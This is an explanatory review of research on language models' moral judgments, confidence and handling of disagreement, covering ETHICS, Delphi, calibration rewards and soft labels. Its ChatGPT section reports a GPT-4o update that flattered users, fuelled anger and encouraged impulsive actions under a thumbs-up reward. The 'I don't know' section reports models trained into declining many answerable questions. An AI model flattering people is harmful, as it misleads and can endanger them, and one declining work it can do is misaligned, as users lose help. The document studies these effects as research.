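Huang's graded ratings suggest that most of the tested models have a stable underlying judgment of each dilemma, even though many other factors affect their verdicts. Each model rated how acceptable an act was on several scales, with different wordings and with the ends swapped, and also rated the alternative to the act. On an axis from −1 to +1, ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between formats, while ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 points.

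Not all models are this stable. Ratings from Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, varied by 0.40 between formats when it answered directly and by 0.18 when it reasoned first. Another small open model, Nemotron-3-Nano, rated nearly everything close to the middle, so its ratings were fairly steady but gave little information about how it judged any dilemma.

In another test, Huang asked the models to state in their own words the one thing they would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models then read each answer and recorded which course the model had chosen. Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers, and in those cases they always agreed on what it was. The choices also agreed well with the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas.

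The two methods agree because neither shows the model an answer word or a list of options to favor. Averaging the yes-or-no answers over all the reversals gives a similar result because these biases then cancel. The correlation shows only that a model ranks the dilemmas in much the same order under each method. It would stay high even if free text made every answer somewhat more permissive.

Gemini 3 Flash's responses suggest that the ratings measure views. On several dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, it rated the sacrifice acceptable where most models rated it unacceptable. On one of them it gave +0.99, while the other leading models averaged −0.67. It also argued for the sacrifice in its written explanations and chose it in its free-text answers. The question format alone would be unlikely to produce all three results, though their consistency doesn't show that the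 view is well reasoned.

### Model habits and human habits

Human and model results can be put on the same scale. The survey experiment on the causes of crime gives a score of +0.16, and Rugg's question about forbidding or allowing speeches gives −0.21. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people differ from Huang's, but Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 is several times larger in magnitude than either.

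The models' habits also differ in kind from people's. People who acquiesce are accepting a claim, but Sonnet's lean followed the printed word and its place on the page, and it disappeared when letters stood for the verdicts. People reading a list also tend to favor early options, while the Claude models with a clear position preference mostly favored the last one. These differences do not hold for every model. Luna's answers with letters, and those of four of Braun's models with "agree" and "disagree", look more like human acquiescence.

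Several models leaned less toward "yes" or "no" when they reasoned first, much as people acquiesce less when they put in more effort. But a developer who uses a model in place of human raters cannot use the usual correction for acquiescence. Sonnet 4.5 already answers "no" about 95% of the time, so subtracting ten points from "yes" would push its answers further in the wrong direction.

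## Systems built on simple verdicts: ETHICS, Delphi and a ChatGPT update

Companies publish little about how they train their chatbots, so tests of finished models seldom show where a tendency toward "no" came from. Two older research projects, ETHICS (2020) and Delphi (2021), published their moral questions, reference answers and training methods, so readers can compare what the models learned with the answer key. In 2025 OpenAI also gave an unusually detailed account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong after the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

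None of the three used a verdict-only reward on contested questions. ETHICS and Delphi used supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI rewarded responses that users approved of, not ones that matched a reference answer. Nobody trained a comparison model on reasons, so these cases can show what went wrong but not whether training on reasons would have prevented it.

### How ETHICS got its labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for measuring how well models predict common moral judgments. It has parts for justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The commonsense part is the closest to a yes-or-no question. Each of its roughly 21,000 scenarios describes something the narrator did, and the model must predict whether people would call it clearly wrong.

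Paid workers wrote the short scenarios in pairs. In one the narrator does something clearly wrong, and in the other something not clearly wrong. The "not clearly wrong" label therefore covers good, neutral and debatable actions. The long scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong.

The researchers then tried to remove anything contested. Five other workers relabeled each short scenario, and it stayed in the set only if at least four agreed. To be included, a Reddit post needed at least 100 votes, with 95% on one side. The researchers also told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing, which would have excluded the question about the doctor and the terminally ill patient.

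The ban on topics probably did more to keep out divisive questions than the vote among five workers. If 70% of people say yes to a question, at least four of five random raters will agree 56% of the time, and an evenly split question will pass 37.5% of the time. The Reddit rule is much stricter, because a question that divides people 70–30 will almost never produce a 95% majority among 100 independent votes.

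All the labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. When workers in India relabeled the commonsense test, their majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the disagreements came from unfamiliar idioms rather than different values.

### Accuracy on ordinary and filtered tests

The researchers built the harder of ETHICS's two test sets, the "Hard Test," by adversarial filtration, which is meant to remove examples that a model can answer from superficial cues. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits until every example had a score. The examples that the models got most badly wrong became the Hard Test.

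The best model averaged 71.0% across the five parts on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the filtered one. Random guessing would average only 24.2%, because some parts count an answer as correct only if the model gets a whole group of related examples right. The commonsense scores are easier to interpret, since guessing gets 50%:

| Model | Ordinary test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% |
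| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, given examples in its prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

The word-averaging model ignores word order, so it treats "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" as identical. It still scored 13 points above chance on the ordinary test, so some of the answers can be predicted from vocabulary alone. BERT-base, a small language model, performed competently on the ordinary test but no better than chance on the filtered one.

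However, the size of the fall does not measure how much the models relied on shortcuts. Compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa did the filtering, so the filtered test consists of examples that are hard for this family of models. GPT-3, which the researchers did not train on ETHICS, had the best filtered score, and its score fell by only seven points. The researchers also gave the ordinary test an extra round of agreement checks, so more of the filtered examples may have doubtful labels.

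### Small changes in wording

A few individual cases are more direct evidence of surface patterns. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to get sterilized "to improve the gene pool." The name should make no difference, but changing it to "Ruth" lowered the probability to 46%, which reversed the verdict, and replacing it with "her" lowered the probability to 37%. Changing "advised" to "commanded" in the version with "her" raised the probability to 63%, which is easier to justify because a command is arguably worse than advice.

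Yes-or-no labels are probably not the only cause of these errors. Hendrycks and colleagues trained another model on rankings of how pleasant situations were, and it scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. The models were also small by today's standards. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate errors, so the examples do not show how often wording changed a verdict.

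The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize disagreement. They collected about 1,000 Reddit scenarios with nearly even votes and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. The score is the chance that a model is less certain about a random contested scenario than about a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%.

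Supervised training can preserve disagreement only if the data contains it. The ETHICS training set had a firm label for every example and almost no examples that divided people, and the models learned little about which questions are divisive.

### Delphi's bank of judgments

A year later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington included part of ETHICS in a much larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters that judged any situation a user typed in (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). The public demo received more than four million queries.

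The Norm Bank has 1.67 million items. About 87% come from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations, many taken from Reddit. The rest come from short moral stories, social media posts labeled for offensiveness, short ETHICS scenarios and pairs of actions to compare. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules, but the researchers reworded them as statements and questions and added context to some, so each rule supplied about five items on average. The bank therefore contains far fewer separate human judgments than items.

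Delphi had two main forms of answer. In the free-text form, it classified an act as good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and added a phrase such as "it's rude." In the yes-or-no form, it agreed or disagreed with a moral statement. The researchers made the 478,000 yes-or-no items by taking rules such as "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and using software to reverse them. The original got a yes and the reversal, "It's wrong to turn down trips," got a no.

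This balanced the answers, but people supplied only one label in each reversed pair, so if a worker's rule reflected how a situation was described, the reversed label did too.

### What Delphi's accuracy measured

| Task | Delphi | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Classify an act as bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Classify an act as good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |

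The yes-or-no score may be high because many reversed rules are absurd, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others." The 13-point gap between the last two rows comes from acts for which Delphi confused "good" with "discretionary," meaning "up to you." "Discretionary" was also Delphi's closest label to "it depends," so the easier tests don't show most of its difficulty with that answer.

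Jiang and colleagues emphasize a figure of 92.8%, which equals the average of two results. Crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's written answers were plausible, and approved 91.2% of them in the free-text form and 94.3% in the yes-or-no form. Approving a plausible answer is easier than independently giving the same one, and crowdworkers who tend to agree with what they are shown may approve doubtful answers.

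The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), compares this with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no Norm Bank examples in its prompt. Delphi had the advantage of learning from the same kind of crowd that supplied the test. Training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 examples, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. This suggests that the starting model could already make many of these judgments and needed few examples to learn the format.

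Delphi's verdicts depended on context as well as on single words. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On 259 situations that researchers wrote to test such changes, it scored 88.7%, while GPT-3 scored at most 75.4%. When added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's moved in the same direction every time. This is good evidence that it learned how circumstances affect a verdict, at least in everyday cases. It is harder to tell whether it did so by sound reasoning, because it gave no arguments that anyone could check.

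### When rewording changed the judgment

A diagram in the journal version shows Delphi classifying "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. Delphi classified "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as negative, although the two phrases mean the same thing. It could also give excuses too much weight. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers acknowledged that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, and gave the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

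Journalists and users found more cases. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi labeled "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Each pair differs in meaning as well as wording, since a cyborg is partly human and $15 billion is far more than $15 million. People were looking for embarrassing answers among millions of queries, so these examples show that such failures happened but not how often.

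Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right," it disagreed with 0.2%, or about 16. The errors were most common for groups defined by wealth or class, at about 6%.

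The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as the current state of the world. That is plausible, since "poor people have the right" can be a claim about what happens in practice, while "should have" is only a moral claim. A person might consistently answer the two differently. Still, it is a practical problem for developers that adding one word changed the verdict on about 90 statements about basic rights.

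### Description and moral authority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the task of automating moral judgment as well as to Delphi's mistakes. They argue that even a perfect model of the Norm Bank could only imitate how its contributors judged at the time. That might be useful as a description of opinion. But when someone asks Delphi about an act, the answer "it's wrong" is a judgment about how that person should behave. An earlier version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), called Delphi an inconsistent model of normative ethics, which concerns how people ought to act. The 2022 version extends the criticism to any model that generates moral judgments from text.

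Talat and colleagues compare the method to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Someone could weigh the ox to check the guesses, but moral answers can't be checked that way, so the average opinion may simply be a common prejudice. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which majorities in some parts of Europe support. They also argue that moral views improve through debate, and that a model which turns existing opinions into verdicts leaves nobody to argue with, which they call "populism without democracy."

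"Averaging" describes Delphi only loosely. It was trained on many individual judgments, so its internal probabilities could have reflected some of the disagreement among the workers, but the demo showed users a single answer. Delphi could have been changed to show something like a survey result, such as that 70% of respondents thought an act wrong. That would have answered the objection about presenting description as authority, though not the one about debate.

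In later versions of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is meant only to describe moral common sense, and they release its judgments without endorsing them. They say scientists should not choose moral principles for everyone, so they start from ordinary people's judgments. They base this on a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's views of particular cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice must also correct those views. Jiang and colleagues agree, and so concede an important part of the criticism, that matching most people's judgments is not enough.

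Within days of Delphi's launch, according to Carnegie Council, the researchers added a disclaimer to the website, and they soon required users to accept conditions before asking anything. They then collected new judgments on about 78,000 queries from the demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and used them to train a version called Delphi+. Its answers conflicted with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3% for the original.

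Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks a situation into parts, gets a judgment on each, and adds rules such as "do not kill." It then picks the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better on hostile queries from the demo and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. Users can trace which judgments led to a verdict, so the verdict is somewhat easier to dispute. The 2025 paper still concludes that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions.

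ETHICS and Delphi are now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose chatbots can judge everyday situations without a special moral dataset and later benchmarks grade a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict. The ETHICS and Delphi labels still illustrate a problem for newer methods, because a reinforcement-learning reward built from them would have the same gaps.

### ChatGPT's thumbs-up reward

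On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

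OpenAI says it first trains such models on example responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It does not explain how it turned past clicks into scores for new responses.

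A click, like a yes-or-no verdict, reduces a whole response to one of two values. But a click depends on what the user wanted to hear, while a reference answer is the same for every user. Someone who plans to resign in a rage may approve of a reply that encourages them, and someone who plans to stay may approve of advice to stay. A model can earn both clicks by agreeing with each person. A verdict-only reward would favor agreeing with the user only when the user's view matched the answer key.

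OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback was only one of several causes. The same update also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

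Changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing rewards put a frank reply 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each move the balance 0.2 points toward flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1, so training starts to favor it.

To test this explanation, OpenAI would need to train versions of the model with and without each change and compare how much they flatter people. Its account reports no such comparison. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training. The episode is reasonable evidence that rewarding approval can encourage flattery, but it cannot show how much the new reward contributed.

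OpenAI also missed the problem in its tests before release. It had no test for flattery, and the model did well on its general tests of behavior. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they were likely to favor the same flattery that the reward encouraged. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Afterward it said it would add tests for flattery and allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a release even when user trials look good.

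## Training experiments on confidence and disagreement

Researchers can more easily separate the causes that were mixed together in OpenAI's ChatGPT update by using smaller models, because they can train copies of one model, change only the reward or the labels, and compare the results. Most such experiments on confidence use questions with known answers, so the verdict-only reward becomes a correctness-only reward. Experiments on questions on which human raters disagree mostly use supervised fine-tuning instead.

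### Confidence when the answer is known

Damani and colleagues compared a correctness-only reward with their combined reward, which also subtracts a Brier-score penalty for misstated confidence. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both of the needed paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Both versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on 20,000 questions. The researchers then tested them on HotpotQA and six other question sets, in subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

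| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier-score penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. Correctness-only training improved calibration on HotpotQA but made it worse on the other tasks.

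Both effects fit a model that reports near-total confidence almost every time. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers. The correctness-only model's calibration errors, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other tasks, match its shares of wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, the starting model's average confidence was at most about 93%, so training seems to have raised confidence on all the tasks. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so the calibration error fell. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the calibration error grew.

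The confidence figures also stopped being useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the correctness-only model was no better than chance at assigning higher confidence to the right answer. The model trained with the Brier-score penalty gave the right answer higher confidence 69% of the time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the correctness-only model, because Damani and colleagues asked it to state its confidence only after training. They also trained a second model to estimate the chance that each of the first model's answers was right, and the second model's calibration error on HotpotQA was just 0.07. The answers therefore contained information about whether they were right, but the reward didn't train the first model to report it.

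In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward. During training, its average confidence on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied much less between answers. Rising accuracy can hide growing overconfidence, as on HotpotQA, so they measured calibration error using only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

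They also found that the Brier-score reward reduced overconfidence but left the model noticeably less accurate than the correctness-only reward did. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals. A model's more confident answers are usually right more often, so training for accuracy makes those answers more likely and raises average confidence. Training for calibration lowers an overconfident model's confidence, so the two effects partly cancel when one reward combines both goals.

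Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible model under the combined reward loses no accuracy. A real training run may stop well short of that model, so the proof doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy in practice. To avoid such a loss, Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the words of the reasoning for correctness and the words that state the confidence for calibration. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

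### Content moderation and the last word of the answer

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to moral questions than work on mathematics and trivia does, because in half of its tests the model classifies a message to a chatbot as "safe" or "unsafe". Somebody had to decide where that line lies, although many of the cases are clear. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 labeled examples, either by supervised fine-tuning on the label or by reinforcement learning with a verdict-only reward. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the word "safe" or "unsafe" at the end of its answer.

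| Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 82.2% right, error 16.2 | 83.7% right, error 3.5 | 87.8% right, error 12.2 |
| 4 billion | 74.1% right, error 24.3 | 87.5% right, error 5.3 | 89.0% right, error 11.0 |
| 8 billion | 81.8% right, error 17.3 | 88.1% right, error 3.9 | 88.8% right, error 10.7 |

The errors are calibration errors in percentage points. Reinforcement learning gave the most accurate models, by about three points on average across all the tests, though on this test the lead shrank as the models got larger. But in every row, the reinforcement learning model's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100, as they would for a model that is always certain. Its calibration error fell during training only because it made fewer mistakes.

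To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues had the untrained models answer each question 64 times. In at least 94% of the answers, the final word had a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's own answers more likely, and almost none of these were hesitant.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, where it had reached the opposite label. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model gave the new answer word a probability close to 1 as well. The answer word merely copies the conclusion of the text before it, as Liu and colleagues had suspected of their moderation models. This happens even when that text is about another question.

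This explanation weakens the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning models reasoned before answering, whereas the supervised models gave the label immediately and had no conclusion to copy. The two groups therefore differed in both training method and whether they reasoned. The probability of the answer word is also a poor measure of doubt in a model that reasons. If 45 of 64 attempts end in "unsafe", the model is about 70% sure in one reasonable sense, even if it gives the final word a probability of 0.99 in every attempt. Yaldiz and colleagues show that the final word's probability is overconfident, which matters to a company that uses it to decide which posts a person should review. This overconfidence doesn't show whether training also made the verdicts more uniform across attempts.

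The paper's fix trains the answer word separately. Training pushes the word's probability toward 100% if the verdict matches the label, and toward an even split between the options if it doesn't. This reduced the calibration error by 3 to 8 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The fix would only partly work on the doctor question, where raters split 70–30. If each training step used a random rater's answer, the average target for "yes" would be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 85%, rather than 70%. If every step used the majority label, "yes" would always match and the target would be 100%.

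### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but a correctness-only reward counts that as a mistake. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and told them each time to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They tested the models on word problems that were unsolvable, for example because a necessary number was missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these before training and 8% afterward. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

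When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unsolvable word problems. Its accuracy on solvable problems did not fall on one benchmark but fell by up to 7 points on others. A smaller model's behavior barely changed with this mixture, and it learned to decline only when 30% of the problems were unsolvable. With half the problems unsolvable, another model's average accuracy on solvable ones dropped from about 36% to 25%.

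The habit carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens live. Two of the models declined 94% and 99% of these after training only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The evidence is fairly convincing for mathematics, since the models still solved most of the problems they had solved before. It is weaker for facts, because every question in the factual test was unanswerable, and a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%.

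A developer could instead score "I don't know" between a right and a wrong answer. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a correctness-only reward on questions people typed into a search engine. Its three-level reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Model and reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
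| Llama-3.1-8B, correctness only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three levels | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three levels | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

With the correctness-only reward, both models stopped declining questions altogether. As a result, Qwen gave more right answers but also many more wrong ones. With the three-level reward, the models made few mistakes but declined many questions they could have learned to answer.

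Gao and colleagues attribute the excess caution to the way GRPO compares answers within a group. Early in training, the group for a hard question often contains no right answers, only wrong ones and perhaps an "I don't know". If seven answers are wrong and one declines, the one that declines gets an advantage of +2.65 as long as it scores higher than a wrong answer, no matter by how much. The model therefore learns to decline before it has had much chance to find the right answers. Once it declines every time, it learns nothing more from the groups.

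How much caution is too much depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Under the three-level reward, the cautious Llama averaged 0.23 per question. The method that Gao and colleagues recommend averaged 0.26, with 42.7% of questions answered correctly, 40.6% declined and 16.7% answered incorrectly. By that standard, Llama was slightly too cautious, but it still did better than the correctness-only version, which averaged 0.13.

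Their method rewards "I don't know" only when none of the model's answers to a question is right, which suits facts the model has never learned. It would work poorly on a contested yes-or-no question. An undecided model would usually give both answers, one of which would match the key, so "it depends" would be penalized. But a model with a settled minority view, which said "no" every time to the doctor question when the key recorded "yes", would be rewarded for switching to "I don't know".

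A reward with only two values can still encourage a model to decline to answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had another model compare each response with documents from the web. A response got 0 if the documents contradicted anything in it and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" got 1. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about obscure facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Before training, it had rarely declined questions in either set. On the questions it did answer, its PopQA accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, and its GPQA accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it did about as well as it had before training, which suggests it had not lost knowledge.

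The model did not learn to decline everything, even though declining is always safe under this reward. Chen and colleagues credit the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and that model's existing ability to express uncertainty. The earlier formula for such a penalty shows how the two can work together. Suppose a model starts by saying "yes" 95% of the time and "it depends" 5% of the time, the penalty weight is 0.1, and "it depends" always earns 1. If "yes" matches 98% of raters, the model ends up saying "it depends" 6% of the time. If "yes" matches 70%, it does so 51% of the time. The model hedges more on questions that divide people more, without being told which questions those are.

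The balance depends on the penalty weight. At 0.001, the smaller of the two weights that Chen and colleagues used, the same formula would have the model almost always hedge on both questions. They also stopped training early if other abilities declined, which may have helped. Documents can't settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die, so their fact-checker would probably give "yes", "no" and "it depends" the same reward. But models stop saying "I don't know" because it is scored as a failure, not because the reward has two values, and that does carry over to value training.

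### Training on the votes of several raters

When people disagree about the answer itself, a developer also must choose what to store in the training data. Earlier calculations suggested that supervised fine-tuning on individual raters' answers would preserve their disagreement, while a majority label would erase it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested this on 10,000 small, sometimes blurry pictures that many people had sorted into ten categories. They trained one network on the majority label for each picture, another on the soft label, and a third on one randomly chosen vote per picture, drawing a new vote on each pass through the data.

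The networks trained on soft labels and on single votes did equally well. Both had an average loss of 0.51 against people's votes, compared with 0.73 for majority labels, and a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.07. So one-word answers are enough to teach a network how divided people are, provided that the votes are redrawn often. When the researchers kept the same random vote for 50 passes before drawing again, the loss rose to 0.67, close to the majority-label result. A dataset with one rater per question has a similar problem, because its votes never change.

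*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the most favorable case for soft labels. It compares soft labels with majority labels on pictures, on the politeness of messages, and on whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels gave the same accuracy against the majority label on pictures and politeness, and raised it from 51.8% to 55.3% on sentence pairs. They also brought the predictions closer to the share of raters who chose each label, as measured by KL divergence. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% on this measure, but the figures in its results table work out to 32% for pictures, 13% for sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, or about 20% on average.

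Singh and colleagues also checked whether the models were less certain where people disagreed more. On the sentence task, where about 100 people had judged each item, the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is more than double but still weak. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, which isolates the effect of the labels but may limit how well any version could perform.

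Soft labels have done less well on hate speech and sexism, which are closer to moral judgment. In HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts, three raters labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and disagreed on nearly half. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three versions of a small language model on HateXplain. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs to reach a verdict.

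| Training labels | Accuracy where raters agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

The last column covers posts where raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods repairs the damage done by majority voting, and that developers must instead change how they collect the labels. They suggest replacing the distinction between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm.

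Their accuracy figures don't quite support such a negative view of soft labels, because they measure agreement with the majority label, which soft labels are meant to replace. When three raters split two to one on a post, a randomly chosen one of them agrees with the majority only 67% of the time, so a low score on such posts is partly a result of the measure. A model trained on soft labels should be less confident on divided posts without necessarily changing its verdict, and that is roughly what happened. The per-rater model's confidence fell much further, but averaging 106 opinions would lower confidence in almost any case.

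Muhumuza and colleagues also offer good evidence that the disagreement is real. Raters marked the words that led them to their label. When two raters disagreed about whether a borderline post was hateful or offensive, they had usually marked many of the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones. Careless raters would be unlikely to do this. These raters seem to have read the post in the same way but set the boundary between the two labels in different places.

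In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) separated divided cases from clear ones more carefully. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of its dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The raters split on 34% of the comments. Two language models predicted the majority verdict about equally well whether they were fine-tuned on majority labels, soft labels or per-rater labels. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25.4 points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with per-rater labels.

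The effect behind those averages depended on whether the raters agreed. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on divided comments in seven of eight comparisons, but took them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. This would happen if soft labels simply made a model less extreme about every comment. A model that had learned which comments divide people would have become less sure of those and stayed sure of the rest.

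Bazaid and Zubiaga tested that directly by measuring how well each model could tell divided comments from unanimous ones. The score was how often a model ranked a random divided comment above a random unanimous one, so guessing would score 50%. A simple word-counting program scored 59% to 60%. The fine-tuned models scored 58% to 67%, usually a little higher with soft labels than with majority labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model, did no better than the word-counting program on most of the tests, even though the researchers asked it outright how many of the three raters would say "sexist".

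Some of this failure may come from having only three raters. If 30% of a large group would call a comment sexist, three people drawn at random from it will be unanimous 37% of the time. If only 10% would, the three will split 27% of the time. Three votes will therefore mislabel many contested comments as unanimous and some uncontested ones as divided, so even a model that understood perfectly what divides people would score well below 100%. A developer who wants a model to learn where people disagree probably needs many more than three votes per question, at least for a sample of the questions.

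### Correctness training and the prediction of disagreement

None of these comparisons of labels used a reward. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested finished models for an effect of correctness rewards. They paired reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose abilities come largely from correctness rewards in mathematics and programming, with conventional chatbots built on the same underlying models. They asked each model what share of human raters would give a text a particular label. The texts came from collections on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses.

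On a random sample of texts, the results were mixed. On texts where at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Letting them reason for longer didn't help much. The conventional chatbots usually did better when told to think step by step, so reasoning was not harmful in itself.

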